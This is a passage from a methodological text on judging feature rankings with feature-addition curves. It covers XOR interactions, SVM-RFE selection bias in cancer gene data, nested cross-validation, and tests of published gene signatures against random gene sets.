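| k-nearest-neighbor | Yes | Yes |

Naive Bayes fails because it evaluates each feature separately, and each value of a feature in an XOR pair is equally common in both classes. The quadratic SVM also uses products of two features. If the features are coded as −1 and +1, their product is −1 exactly when they differ, so a single product term captures XOR. The k-nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the most common label among the ten most similar training cases, so it can use any combination of features that makes cases similar.

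Slavkov and colleagues do not explain why the tree-based classifiers failed on the forward curves. A likely reason is that a tree chooses one feature at a time, and splitting on the first member of an XOR pair brings no immediate improvement. All four rankings put strong single features near the top, and a tree would choose these at nearly every split. On the reverse curve, the strong features are added last, so until then a tree has more chance of splitting on an XOR feature by luck and then on its partner.

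A small example shows what this does to the curve. Suppose feature S matches a balanced label 70 percent of the time, the XOR of X1 and X2 matches it 80 percent of the time, and N1 and N2 are coin flips. A good ranking is S, X1, X2, N1, N2. A bad one is S, N1, N2, X1, X2. With independent errors, F1 is again equal to accuracy:

| Number of features | Good ranking, best classifier | Bad ranking, best classifier | Either ranking, naive Bayes |
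|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With naive Bayes, the two rankings have identical forward curves and identical reverse curves. When two curves coincide, the rankings may be equally good, or the classifier may be unable to use the features they rank differently. A plateau is ambiguous in the same way. A reader of the naive Bayes curve would conclude that only one of the five features matters, although X1 and X2 together predict the label better than S does. The linear SVM that Mowery and colleagues used on depression tweets has a similar weakness. If two words were informative only in combination, their chi-square ranking would have missed them and their curve would not have revealed the omission.

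Redrawing the curve with a second classifier that can use interactions would reveal the problem in this example. The 2020 study advises someone who has already chosen a classifier for practical use to draw the curve with that classifier. It advises someone looking for every relevant gene to use several classifiers and, if two equally accurate ones favor different rankings, to keep the top features of both. Overschie notes that results from different papers are impossible to compare because authors use many different scoring classifiers, and therefore recommends also testing ranking methods on artificial data, where one can check a ranking against the known features without a scoring classifier.

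### Real datasets against random rankings

Real data has no true ranking to compare with, so Slavkov and colleagues generated 100 random rankings per dataset and used their average curve as the baseline. The 2018 paper used the same baseline and scored each ranking method by combining how far the forward curve lies above the random average with how far the reverse curve lies below it. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than random. Three of the datasets show how widely the scores vary. "Water" concerns river water quality, and "mll" and "amlPrognosis" contain gene expression measurements from leukemia patients.

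| Dataset | Cases | Features | Classes | Information gain | Random forest | ReliefF | SVM-RFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 292 | 80 | 5 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.144 |
| mll | 72 | 12,533 | 3 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.355 | 0.281 |
| amlPrognosis | 54 | 12,625 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.043 |

On water, all four methods did clearly better than random and about equally well. On mll, ReliefF scored three times as high as information gain and eight times as high as the random forest. On amlPrognosis, all methods scored close to random. With 54 patients, a single patient changes accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and the 2018 paper reports the average of the random rankings but not their spread. Even the best score, 0.056, may therefore be within the range of random rankings.

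The scores are more reliable for comparing methods within one paper than as absolute values. For water, Slavkov's thesis reports values between 0.02 and 0.04, about a fifth of the 2018 values, for what it describes as the same calculation.

Comparison with the random baseline also showed that some rankings were worse than random. On the "waveform" dataset (5,000 cases, 21 features), the random forest scored −0.190, while the other three methods scored between 0.180 and 0.210. Slavkov and colleagues found that the rankings with negative scores ran opposite to those of the other methods, but they do not explain why. A forward curve from a reversed ranking still ends at the same height as any other, because the order no longer matters once all 21 features are included. Without a baseline, a reader could mistake the curve's slow rise for a sign that the information is spread over many features.

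None of the three works mentions recomputing the rankings inside the cross-validation folds. Slavkov's thesis describes ranking each dataset's features first and then cross-validating on the same dataset. If the later studies did the same, selection leakage would favor the four ranking methods over the random rankings. The noise experiment does not have this problem, because its rankings came from the known design of the data.

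### Rankings that change from sample to sample

With so few patients, a different sample could also produce a different ranking. To measure this, Slavkov ranks the features on several samples of the same data and compares every pair of rankings A and B using the Canberra distance:

Ca(A, B) = Σ |rank in A − rank in B| / (rank in A + rank in B)

The sum runs over all features, but changes near the top count most. A feature that moves from first to second adds 1/3, while one that moves from 50th to 51st adds only 1/101. To examine the top k alone, Slavkov treats every lower feature as ranked k + 1. Dividing by the distance expected between random rankings gives an instability score, which is 0 when the top k never changes and about 1 when the rankings agree no better than random ones.

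On the single data, the random forest always separated the nine relevant features from the noise, but the order of those nine changed a lot between samples. Its forward curve started well below those of the other three methods and then climbed to a similar maximum, so the instability was not visible in the plateau alone. ReliefF was stable among the relevant features even on the pair data, where the other three methods produced highly unstable rankings.

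A ranking can be unstable without being wrong. The three features that match the label 80 percent of the time are equally good, so any order among them is correct. But an analyst who publishes the name of the top-ranked gene needs to know whether another sample would have put a different gene first. The analyst can find out by ranking the features again on resampled data, but not from a forward curve, as the swap of A1 and A2 showed.

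Slavkov also tried combining the rankings from many resamples into one. Taking the mean or median rank improved the random forest's curves, and 50 resamples were enough. Combining rankings made no visible difference to the other methods, whose rankings were already more stable.

### RAMPART

A newer ranking method, RAMPART, takes this averaging much further. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* introduced it in 2025 for researchers who can follow up only a few top-ranked features, such as geneticists planning laboratory tests. RAMPART draws thousands of "minipatches", each a random subset of the cases and features (125 cases and 10 features in the main simulations). It fits a small model to each minipatch, ranks the features in it, and averages each feature's rank over all the minipatches that include it. It then discards the lower half of the features and repeats the process on the rest, so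 that most of the computation goes to the leading candidates.

The simulations had 500 features, of which only the first ten affected the outcome. Their weights decreased in equal steps, from 10 times a constant for the first feature to 1 times that constant for the tenth. The researchers compared each estimated ranking with this true order using rank-biased overlap, or RBO:

RBO = 0.3 · Σ 0.7^(s−1) · (number of features shared by the two top-s lists) / s

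The sum runs from s = 1 to 10. A perfect ranking scores 0.97. Swapping the first two features lowers the score by 0.3, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by 0.002. Over 100 simulations per setting, RAMPART had the highest scores for both classification and regression. Its lead over SHAP, permutation importance and the models' own importance scores was largest when the signal was strong and neighboring features were correlated.

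RAMPART's ranking agreed best with the known order, and it also gave the lowest error on the curves from the classification test described earlier. That test used 70 percent of the cases for training and the rest for testing. It covered only uncorrelated features, although the researchers had measured RBO with correlated features too. They describe no random-order baseline, so the curves show how the ranking methods compare with one another but not how far each is above chance.

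The curves and RBO are sensitive to different mistakes, even when they rank the same method highest. Swapping the first two features lowers the RBO score by almost a third but changes the curve only at k = 1. In the simulation with the strongest signal and linear effects, the best possible accuracy would be about 67 percent with the first feature alone and about 65 percent with the second alone. Leaving out the tenth feature would lower the best possible accuracy from 94.4 to 94.2 percent. With 250 cases, the sample size in the larger simulations, the test set has only 75 cases, so an accuracy of 94 percent has a standard error of 2.7 points. A curve from one such dataset could not show whether a ranking had found the tenth feature.

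The simulations included no XOR pairs or other interactions. RAMPART would probably have performed poorly on them, because a minipatch of 10 features out of 500 seldom contains both members of a pair. In the first round of 2,000 minipatches, a given pair would appear together 0.7 times on average. In minipatches without its partner, each member would look like noise, so the chance that both survived the first cut would be about one in four.

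## Choosing cancer genes and testing them on the same patients

On the real datasets, Slavkov ranked features using the same cases later used to compute the curve. This distorts the curve most when features far outnumber cases. Cancer genomics is the classic example, because a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Two 2002 papers reported very different error rates for the same selection method on the same leukemia and colon cancer data, mainly because only one kept the test samples out of the gene selection.

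### Recursive feature elimination with a support vector machine

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, introduced SVM-RFE. Their linear support vector machine computes a weighted sum of the gene expression values and adds a constant, and the sign of the result gives the class. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. The method has five steps:

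1. Standardize every gene to the same mean and spread, so that the weights are comparable.
2. Train the support vector machine on the genes that remain.
3. Square each gene's weight.
4. Remove the gene with the smallest square, and place it in the ranking just above the genes removed earlier.
5. Go back to step 2 until no genes remain.

Training minimizes half the sum of the squared weights while keeping the classes separated. Setting one weight to zero changes this quantity by half the weight's square, so the square estimates how much the gene matters to the current classifier. The estimate is only good for removing one gene at a time, so the method retrains after each removal.

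Guyon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of retraining with two copies of a feature x₁ and three copies of an equally useful feature x₂. A single training run divides the weight among the copies, giving 1/4 to each copy of x₁ and 1/6 to each copy of x₂, so the top two features are both copies of x₁. With retraining, the remaining copies of x₂ gain weight as others are removed, and the last two features are one copy of x₁ and one of x₂. Removing genes one by one is slow, so analysts often remove half of the remaining genes at each step.

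### Which samples ranked the genes and which scored them

The leukemia data contain 72 samples with 7,129 genes each, and the task is to tell two types of leukemia apart. For their main curve, Guyon and colleagues ranked the genes on 38 samples and tested on the other 34. They also computed leave-one-out accuracy on the 38, which means training on 37 samples, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every sample. Selected points from the curve are:

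| Genes | Leave-one-out accuracy, 38 ranking samples | Accuracy, 34 test samples |
|---|---|---|
| 7,129 | 95% | 85% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |
| 64 | 100% | 94% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 97% | 91% |
| 2 | 97% | 88% |
| 1 | 92% | 79% |

The 34 test samples were not used to rank the genes, so the right-hand column is free of selection leakage at any fixed number of genes. The difference between the columns does not measure leakage, because it is already 10 points with all 7,129 genes, before any selection, and Guyon and colleagues found that the two groups of samples came from different sources. Zero errors in 34 is a strong result, although a true error rate of 8 percent could still produce it about one time in twenty.

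The paper's two most striking results come from other runs, which used every sample to rank the genes. One result is a pair of leukemia genes that gave no leave-one-out errors. The pair was chosen from a ranking on all 72 samples and then tested on the same 72.

The other result is the 98 percent accuracy with four colon genes. The colon data have 2,000 genes and 62 samples, 40 from tumors and 22 from normal tissue. Guyon and colleagues first ranked the genes on 31 samples and tested on the other 31, where their best classifier used eight genes and made three errors. They then ranked the genes on all 62 samples and computed leave-one-out accuracy on the same 62. With four genes, 61 of the 62 predictions were correct. Each prediction came from a classifier trained without that sample, but the sample had already been used to choose the four genes.

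They pooled the samples because, with only 31, the top-ranked gene was a smooth muscle gene, and normal samples contain more muscle than tumors do. The classifier was therefore detecting tissue composition instead of cancer, which makes the gene a shortcut feature. With all 62 samples, the highest-ranked smooth muscle gene was at rank 41. Using every sample may well have improved the ranking, but it left none for an unbiased test.

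The paper also shows that a perfect leave-one-out score can be misleading. Starting from genes that SVM-RFE had selected on the leukemia training samples, Guyon and colleagues searched through combinations and easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors and a wide gap between the classes. On the 34 test samples, this pair made 13 errors, only one fewer than always guessing the more common type. SVM-RFE had done well on the test samples, and they took this contrast as a sign that it has some built-in protection against overfitting.

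### The objection and the corrected curves

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, objected that such scores ignore the selection step. Cross-validation estimates how a procedure will perform on new patients, and choosing the genes is part of the procedure. In what they call internal cross-validation, the analyst chooses the genes from all the patients before cross-validation starts, so the test patients have already influenced the classifier. In external cross-validation, the analyst removes the test patients first and repeats the whole gene selection on the rest, usually selecting different genes each time.

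To measure the bias in the colon data, they randomly split the 62 samples into 31 for training and 31 for testing, ran SVM-RFE on the training half only, and repeated this 50 times. The average test error was at least 17.5 percent, whatever the number of genes. Guyon and colleagues found three errors in 31 on their single split, a rate of 10 percent, which is within the sampling error of that average.

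One error in 62 gives an F1 of 0.99 for tumors. An error rate of 17.5 percent, split evenly between missed tumors and false alarms, gives 0.86. Always answering "tumor" gives 0.78, so the higher error rate removes most of the apparent improvement over that baseline.

Part of the 17.5 percent is due to the small training sets. When Ambroise and McLachlan used all the samples with external 10-fold cross-validation, they estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for leukemia, where the classes are easier to separate. The bias also appeared when they replaced SVM-RFE with forward selection, which adds one gene at a time, and used a different linear classifier. The internal error on the colon data was then 6.5 percent with three genes, while the external error was about 15 percent with eight or more.

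The corrected SVM-RFE curves still have a plateau. The error hardly changed until about 64 genes were left, then rose sharply. The data therefore support the claim that a few dozen genes can classify patients about as well as thousands, but not that four can do so with 98 percent accuracy.

Six colon samples may be mislabeled. After deleting them, Ambroise and McLachlan estimated a bias of almost zero. They don't consider this a rebuttal, because removing the samples that are hard to classify would bring the error close to zero with any set of genes.

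For a correct estimate, they recommend either of two methods, both of which repeat the gene selection every time. The first is external 10-fold cross-validation, which they prefer to leave-one-out because leave-one-out estimates vary too much from sample to sample. The second is the .632+ bootstrap. A bootstrap sample consists of n draws with replacement from the n patients, and on average it contains about 63.2 percent of them. The analyst selects genes and trains on each bootstrap sample and tests on the patients it missed, which gives an error rate B1. This is too pessimistic because each training set has fewer distinct patients than the full data. The method therefore mixes it with AE, the error on the training data, which is too optimistic:

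estimate = (1 − w) · AE + w · B1, where w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368r) and r = (B1 − AE)/(γ − AE)

Here γ is the error rate expected if the genes carried no information, and r measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1. The more the classifier overfits, the more weight B1 gets. If AE is 0, B1 is 0.20 and γ is 0.46, then r is 0.43, w is 0.75, and the estimate is 0.15. On the colon data, the bootstrap was more biased than 10-fold cross-validation, but its typical error was slightly smaller.

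### How chance produces a good curve

Ambroise and McLachlan also ran SVM-RFE on the colon samples after shuffling the labels, so that any link between genes and cancer was accidental. Over 20 shuffles, the average internal leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10 percent with eight. The two corrected estimates were between 40 and 45 percent, roughly the error expected from guessing each class in proportion to its frequency. An internal curve can therefore rise steeply and level off near a perfect score even when no gene is related to the disease.

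This happens because the strongest of many noise genes correlates well with the label by chance. With 62 samples, the correlation between a noise gene and the label has a standard error of about 1/√62 = 0.127. A single noise gene's correlation would rarely exceed 0.25 in either direction, but the strongest of 2,000 independent noise genes typically reaches about 0.44. Real genes are not independent, but this may matter little. In simulations by Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, the strongest chance correlation among 1,000 noise variables did not seem to depend much on whether half of the variables were strongly correlated with one another.

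Several noise genes together classify the 62 samples even better than one does, though they would be useless on new patients. The four strongest of the 2,000 have correlations of about 0.39 to 0.44 with the label, and their best weighted sum has a correlation of about 0.67, which is enough to classify about 84 percent of the samples correctly. The eight strongest classify about 90 percent correctly, in line with the result for shuffled labels. Leaving out one sample at a time barely lowers these figures because the weights change little and the choice of genes does not change.

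Fewer samples and more genes make the problem worse. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation with 20 samples and 6,000 noise genes, where the strongest chance correlation is typically about 0.76. Selecting genes before cross-validation gave no errors in 90.2 percent of the simulated datasets, while selecting them inside cross-validation gave a median of 11 errors in 20, as expected from guessing.

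The leak can be just as large in recent work. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) compared the two procedures on blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They chose 50 of 22,277 gene measurements by how much they differed between patients and controls. The AUROC was 0.998 when they used all 59 people to choose the measurements and 0.711 when they used only the training folds.

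They also chose measurements by variance and found no inflation. That comparison is weak evidence because the classifier was at chance under both procedures, and with 1,000 measurements its fitted weights were all zero. The better argument for filtering by variance is that it doesn't use the labels, so it cannot favor genes that match the test patients' labels by accident.

Selection leakage is much smaller in ordinary tables of data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 datasets with a median of 18 features and about 1,900 cases. Leakage from feature selection was negligible at typical sizes, and added an average of 0.018 to AUROC on 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten cases. By comparison, the colon data have 32 features per case.

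### Choosing k from the same curve

External cross-validation gives a fair estimate at each number of genes fixed in advance. If the analyst then picks the k with the best score and reports that score, a second leak appears. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, measured both leaks on one dataset. They used SVM-RFE with 5,422 genes from the tumors of 78 breast cancer patients, 34 of whom developed metastases within five years. The error rates at selected points were:

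| Genes | Internal error | External error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,422 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The two columns agree when all the genes are used, because there is nothing to select. The internal error then falls to 0.10 at 64 genes, while the external error stays between 0.29 and 0.42. Eight genes tie for the lowest external error, but that dip is probably luck, because an error rate near 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 78 patients and the neighboring points are much worse. When McLachlan and colleagues also corrected for the choice of k, the estimate rose from 0.29 to 0.37. Predicting "no metastases" for everyone would give an error of 0.44.

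This second leak is smaller with more patients. On an enlarged set of 240 patients, the lowest external error was 0.26, at 128 genes, and the correction raised it only to 0.28.

The lowest error estimate on the curve is too optimistic because the estimates vary by chance. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, explain this with K settings that have the same true error. If each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below that error, and the estimates are independent, the lowest one falls below it with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97 percent for five settings. Neighboring points on a feature-addition curve share most of their genes, so their estimates are not independent and the bias is smaller than this formula suggests.

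Varma and Simon measured the bias on datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 noise genes. Their classifier had a setting that controls how many genes it uses, so tuning that setting amounts to choosing k. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8 percent and was below 30 percent in 18.5 percent of the datasets, although the true error was 50 percent.

In Roth's comparison, picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised AUROC by 0.040 on average over picking one at random. Some of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth attributes the gain that remains in very large datasets to these differences.

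### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat the choice of k as part of training. Nested cross-validation has an inner loop that chooses k and an outer loop that tests the result on patients who had no part in the choice. The idea is older than gene expression data. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had already defined the same procedure as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". With F1 as the score, it looks like this:

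```
divide the patients into 10 outer parts
for each outer part T:
    R = all patients outside T
    divide R into 9 inner parts
    for each inner part V:
        rank the genes on R without V
        for each k:
            train on the top k genes, using R without V
            store the outputs for the patients in V
    choose the k and threshold with the best F1 on the stored outputs
    rank the genes again, using all of R
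    train on the top k genes, using all of R
    predict the patients in T with the chosen threshold
compute one F1 from the predictions for all outer parts
```

Any earlier screening that uses the labels also belongs inside the loops. McLachlan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome. With all 70 genes, the error was 0.23 when they selected the genes once using all 78 patients, and 0.32 when they selected them separately in each training fold. Other researchers can't make this correction if a study releases data only for its selected genes.

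To draw the feature-addition curve without selection leakage, the analyst drops the inner loop and records the outer predictions at every k. The curve shows how performance changes with the number of genes, while the nested score estimates performance after choosing k. To build the final classifier for new patients, the analyst runs the inner procedure once on the full dataset.

The main drawback is computing time. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the number of model fits as K₀(K₁m + 1) for K₀ outer parts, K₁ inner parts and m settings. With ten outer parts, nine inner parts and 14 values of k, that is 1,270 fits, not counting the training that SVM-RFE needs to rank the genes.

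In Varma and Simon's noise data, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2 percent, close to the true 50 percent. A more likely cause of the excess than the one they give is that leaving out one sample from two equal classes puts its class in the minority, which biases the classifier toward the other class. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample cannot help when the data contain no signal. In data with ten informative genes, the nested estimate was 35.3 percent and the true error was 32.0 percent.

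A nested cross-validation score evaluates the gene-selection procedure, because each outer fold may select different genes. Datta and Miranda Soberanis chose 50 measurements in each of 15 training folds, and only 19 appeared in at least half of the folds. The average AUROC of 0.811 is evidence that the selection method works on these data, but not that any particular set of 50 genes is unusually predictive. Random gene sets can also predict well on held-out data.

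## Breast cancer signatures compared with random genes

Excluding the test patients from gene selection avoids inflating the score, but the score may still depend little on which genes are chosen. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, showed this by comparing 47 published gene signatures with random genes. A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined expression serves as a marker, for example of how dangerous a tumor is.

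Many of the 47 signatures came from researchers who studied a mechanism, such as wound healing, in cell cultures or animals, found genes whose expression changes with it, and then showed that these genes predict survival in patients. They took this prediction as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer. An author reasons the same way when taking a high F1 for the top ten features as proof that those ten matter.

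### The 47 signatures

Venet and colleagues used data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom died during follow-up. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of its genes, which is the weighted sum that varies most from patient to patient. They split the patients at the median of this sum and compared survival in the two halves using a hazard ratio (the death rate in one half divided by the rate in the other) and a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the split had nothing to do with survival).

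The researchers first tested three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer, taken from studies of how laughing after a meal affects blood cells, where skin cells sit on the body, and the brains of mice that other mice had defeated. All three predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05. The researchers then took 1,890 gene sets from a database that covers all of biomedicine and matched each with a random set of the same size. At the same threshold, 67 percent of the database sets and 77 percent of the random sets predicted survival. If genes had no relation to survival, about 5 percent of the random sets would have done so.

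The main comparison used 1,000 random signatures of the same size for each published one. By the ordinary test, 42 of the 47 published signatures predicted survival. But 28 of the 47 were not significantly better than random, meaning they did not beat at least 95 percent of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. (The body of the paper gives 18 successes, which would leave 29 failures, but its percentages fit 19 and 28.) In a second cohort, and with recurrence as the outcome, 29 to 35 percent of the published signatures beat at least 95 percent of the random ones.

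Larger random sets predicted survival more often. A single gene did so 26 percent of the time, and random sets of more than 100 genes did so more than 90 percent of the time. At the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random sets predicted survival.

These scores measure association with survival, not F1, but the same comparison works for F1 because it only requires that the random sets have the same size, data and procedure as the chosen set. An ordinary p-value tests a gene set against the assumption of no association, much as a reader might compare an F1 with the score of a classifier that uses no features. When most features carry some information, almost any set beats that baseline. Starmans, Fung and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple but Highly Effective Approach to Evaluate the Prognostic Performance*, ran a similar test with AUROC on data that included the same 295 patients.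 In those patients, a published wound signature had an ordinary p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ and a p-value of 0.018 when compared with random signatures.

Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, applied the test to a classifier that separates patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from healthy people. They chose ten genes using one group of patients, and the classifier reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on 53 people from an independent cohort. But 12.5 percent of 2,000 random ten-gene panels also reached 1.000. This is less surprising given that 83 percent of the 9,983 available genes differed between the septic and healthy groups.

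For a doctor, the useful comparison is between sepsis patients and other seriously ill patients. When Kolev and colleagues tested the procedure on 242 sepsis patients and 75 intensive-care patients without an infection, AUROC fell to 0.730. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labeled 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic. Its F1 was 0.868, compared with 0.866 for labeling everyone septic.

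### One signal behind thousands of genes

Random genes predict breast cancer survival because the expression of so many genes reflects how fast a tumor's cells divide (proliferation). Tumors differ in this rate, which doctors have long used to predict outcome, and dividing cells express thousands of specific genes. To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues used data from 36 normal tissues to find the 131 genes whose expression most closely followed that of PCNA, which encodes a protein involved in copying DNA. A tumor's proliferation index is the median expression of those genes.

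In the 295 patients, 58 percent of all measured genes correlated significantly with the index. Many of these correlations may be weak, since a correlation of about 0.12 is already significant with that many patients. But weak correlations add up. Suppose each gene has a correlation r with proliferation and otherwise varies independently. The sum of k such genes then has this correlation with proliferation:

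r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

With r = 0.12, the result is 0.12 for one gene, 0.36 for ten and 0.77 for a hundred. So a large random set can measure proliferation quite well, whichever genes it contains.

To test the explanation, Venet and colleagues removed the index's effect from the data. For each gene, they fitted a straight line predicting its expression from the index, then replaced the expression values with their deviations from that line plus the gene's average. The published signatures became much weaker predictors of survival, although a few stayed strong. To check whether the adjustment had weakened them simply by damaging the data, the researchers repeated it after shuffling the index values among the patients, and the signatures predicted survival as well as they had before any adjustment. In the unadjusted data, how closely a signature followed the index explained about 90 percent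 of the variation in the hazard ratios.

Earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues tested this approach on a stem cell signature by deleting every gene that appeared in any of three cell-cycle lists. The strongest correlations with the index disappeared, but the remaining genes were still far more correlated with it than genes in general. The deletion failed because the proliferation signal is present in over half of the measured genes, far more than any such list contains.

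In *Evaluating a Glioma Transcriptomic Signature Against a Clinical Reference Model*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) found the same in glioma, a type of brain tumor. Their 20-gene risk score had a correlation of 0.72 with a proliferation score, though it contained no standard proliferation genes.

Proliferation does not always explain why random gene sets predict survival. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, tested random sets of 64 genes on 34 cancer datasets. In 17 of them, the sets predicted survival more often than expected by chance, and adjusting for proliferation removed the effect in only two of those 17. In Shimoni's breast cancer data, the adjustment reduced the share of random sets that predicted survival from 21 to 14 percent.

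Shimoni suggests that tumor subtypes are often the reason random gene sets predict survival, because subtypes can differ both in survival and in the expression of many genes. The effect was largest in a dataset that pooled two kinds of brain tumor with very different prognoses, where 99 percent of random sets predicted survival. When Shimoni divided the breast cancer patients into clusters with similar gene expression, between 2 and 10 percent of random sets predicted survival within each cluster. Smaller groups make any effect harder to detect, but this explains only part of the result. Across all cancers with an unusual share of successful random sets, the anomaly disappeared in 65 of 106 clusters, but in only 32 random groups of the same sizes.

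### A random-set test for a feature-addition curve

An analyst can run the same-size test without knowing the common cause. It works for genes, text statistics or units inside a language model:

1. Fix the data splits, the learner, the tuning procedure and the values of k.
2. Draw M random orders of the features. The first k features in each order form a random set of size k. Drawing M separate random sets at each k also works, but only whole orders give complete random curves.
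3. Train and score a classifier on every random set exactly as for the ranking under test.
4. At each k, count the random sets with an F1 at least as high as the ranking's, and compute

p = (1 + number at least as good)/(1 + M)

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the ranking's own set counts as one of the draws. If the ranking were no better than chance, its set would be equally likely to take any place among the M + 1. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(M + 1), or 0.05 when M = 19. The ranking must come from the training data alone to avoid selection leakage.

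The following scores are invented. An analyst ranks 200 features, draws 999 random orders and computes F1 at five values of k:

| Number of features | F1 of the ranking | Average F1 of random orders | Random orders at least as good | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 11 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 24 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 89 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 239 | 0.240 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 419 | 0.420 |
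| Mean of the five | 0.754 | 0.672 | 17 | 0.018 |

At k = 10, for example, p is (1 + 89)/(1 + 999) = 0.090. The ranking's curve levels off around there, but about 9 percent of random orders do at least as well with ten features, so the evidence that the top ten are special is weak.

The five p-values also give the ranking five chances to reach significance. A simple correction requires one of them to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, and none is. The last row avoids this problem by reducing each curve to its mean F1 and comparing the ranking's mean with the 999 random means. The p-value of 0.018 is good evidence that the ranking as a whole beats chance, provided the analyst chose this summary before seeing the results. Similarly, Kolev and colleagues found that their signature beat random panels at k = 5 with a p-value of 0.044, but they point out that this was one of eight comparisons. The share of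 random panels that matched the signature rose to 26.9 percent at k = 20 and 47.9 percent at k = 50.

The result also depends on which features the random sets can include. When Kolev and colleagues drew random panels only from the 300 genes that had passed their first filter, 67.6 percent matched the signature, up from 12.5 percent. Most of the benefit of gene selection came from the filter, and the final choice of ten genes added no detectable improvement.

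Yasar and colleagues argue that random sets should always come from the pool available to the selection procedure. They scored their glioma signature with the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a risk score ranks correctly by survival. The p-value against random sets from the 200 candidate genes, excluding the signature's own, was 0.015 in one validation cohort and 0.154 in an external one. Narrowing the pool to the top 100 genes raised the p-value in the external cohort to 0.473.

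They also expect that drawing random genes from the whole genome-wide list would make almost any such signature look significant. That is too strong as a general rule, because Kolev and colleagues drew from all 9,983 genes and their signature still failed. For a feature-addition curve, the right pool is the set of features that was ranked. If the analyst discarded features before ranking, drawing from the full list tests the filter and the ranking together.

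Shuffling the labels is a different test from comparing the chosen genes with random ones. Kolev and colleagues reran their whole selection procedure on 1,000 sets of shuffled labels, and none matched the AUROC of 1.000. So the procedure had detected a real signal for sepsis, even though its ten genes were no better than many random panels. A paper that reports only the label test has not shown that its ranking selects better genes than random choice does.

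### Passing and failing

A ranking that passes the random-set test orders the features better than chance for this task and learner, but it may not be the only good ranking. With 95 noise features added to the five-feature example, a ranking passes at k = 1 with a p-value of about 0.02 whether it starts with A1 or with its copy, A2.

Passing the random-gene test doesn't show that the features are causes either. In Venet and colleagues' data, hazard ratios followed the proliferation index so closely that a signature could beat random genes by measuring proliferation better than they do. Beck, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Significance Analysis of Prognostic Signatures*, tested 5,320 gene sets on a large collection of breast cancer data. By the ordinary test, 28 percent predicted survival, and 14 percent beat random sets. A third test required a set to contain unusually many genes that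 predict survival individually, and 11 percent passed all three. Among the best of these was a set of cell-division genes, so the random-set test had not removed proliferation as a common cause.

A correct ranking can also fail this test. In the original five-feature example, 24 of the 120 possible orders have a mean F1 at least as high as the correct ranking's, so its exact p-value is 0.20. With so few features, most of them informative, random orders score too well for any ranking to stand out. A perfect score causes a similar problem, because a random set can match it but no ranking can exceed it. Venet and colleagues add that their result has no bearing on clinical usefulness. A signature that does no better than random genes may still predict survival accurately.

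### Replies to the random-gene result

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, object that Venet and colleagues counted an association in either direction as a success. A biological signature predicts a direction, for example that high expression means worse survival, and a random set would get the direction right only half the time. The correction is fair, but halving the 77 percent of random sets that predicted survival still leaves about 38 percent, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. With the correction, some of the 28 signatures that narrowly failed could pass, but not the 11 below the median, because more than a quarter of the random sets would still beat them. The objection does not apply to F1 curves, because the classifier learns each feature's direction in training and F1 counts only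 correct predictions as successes.

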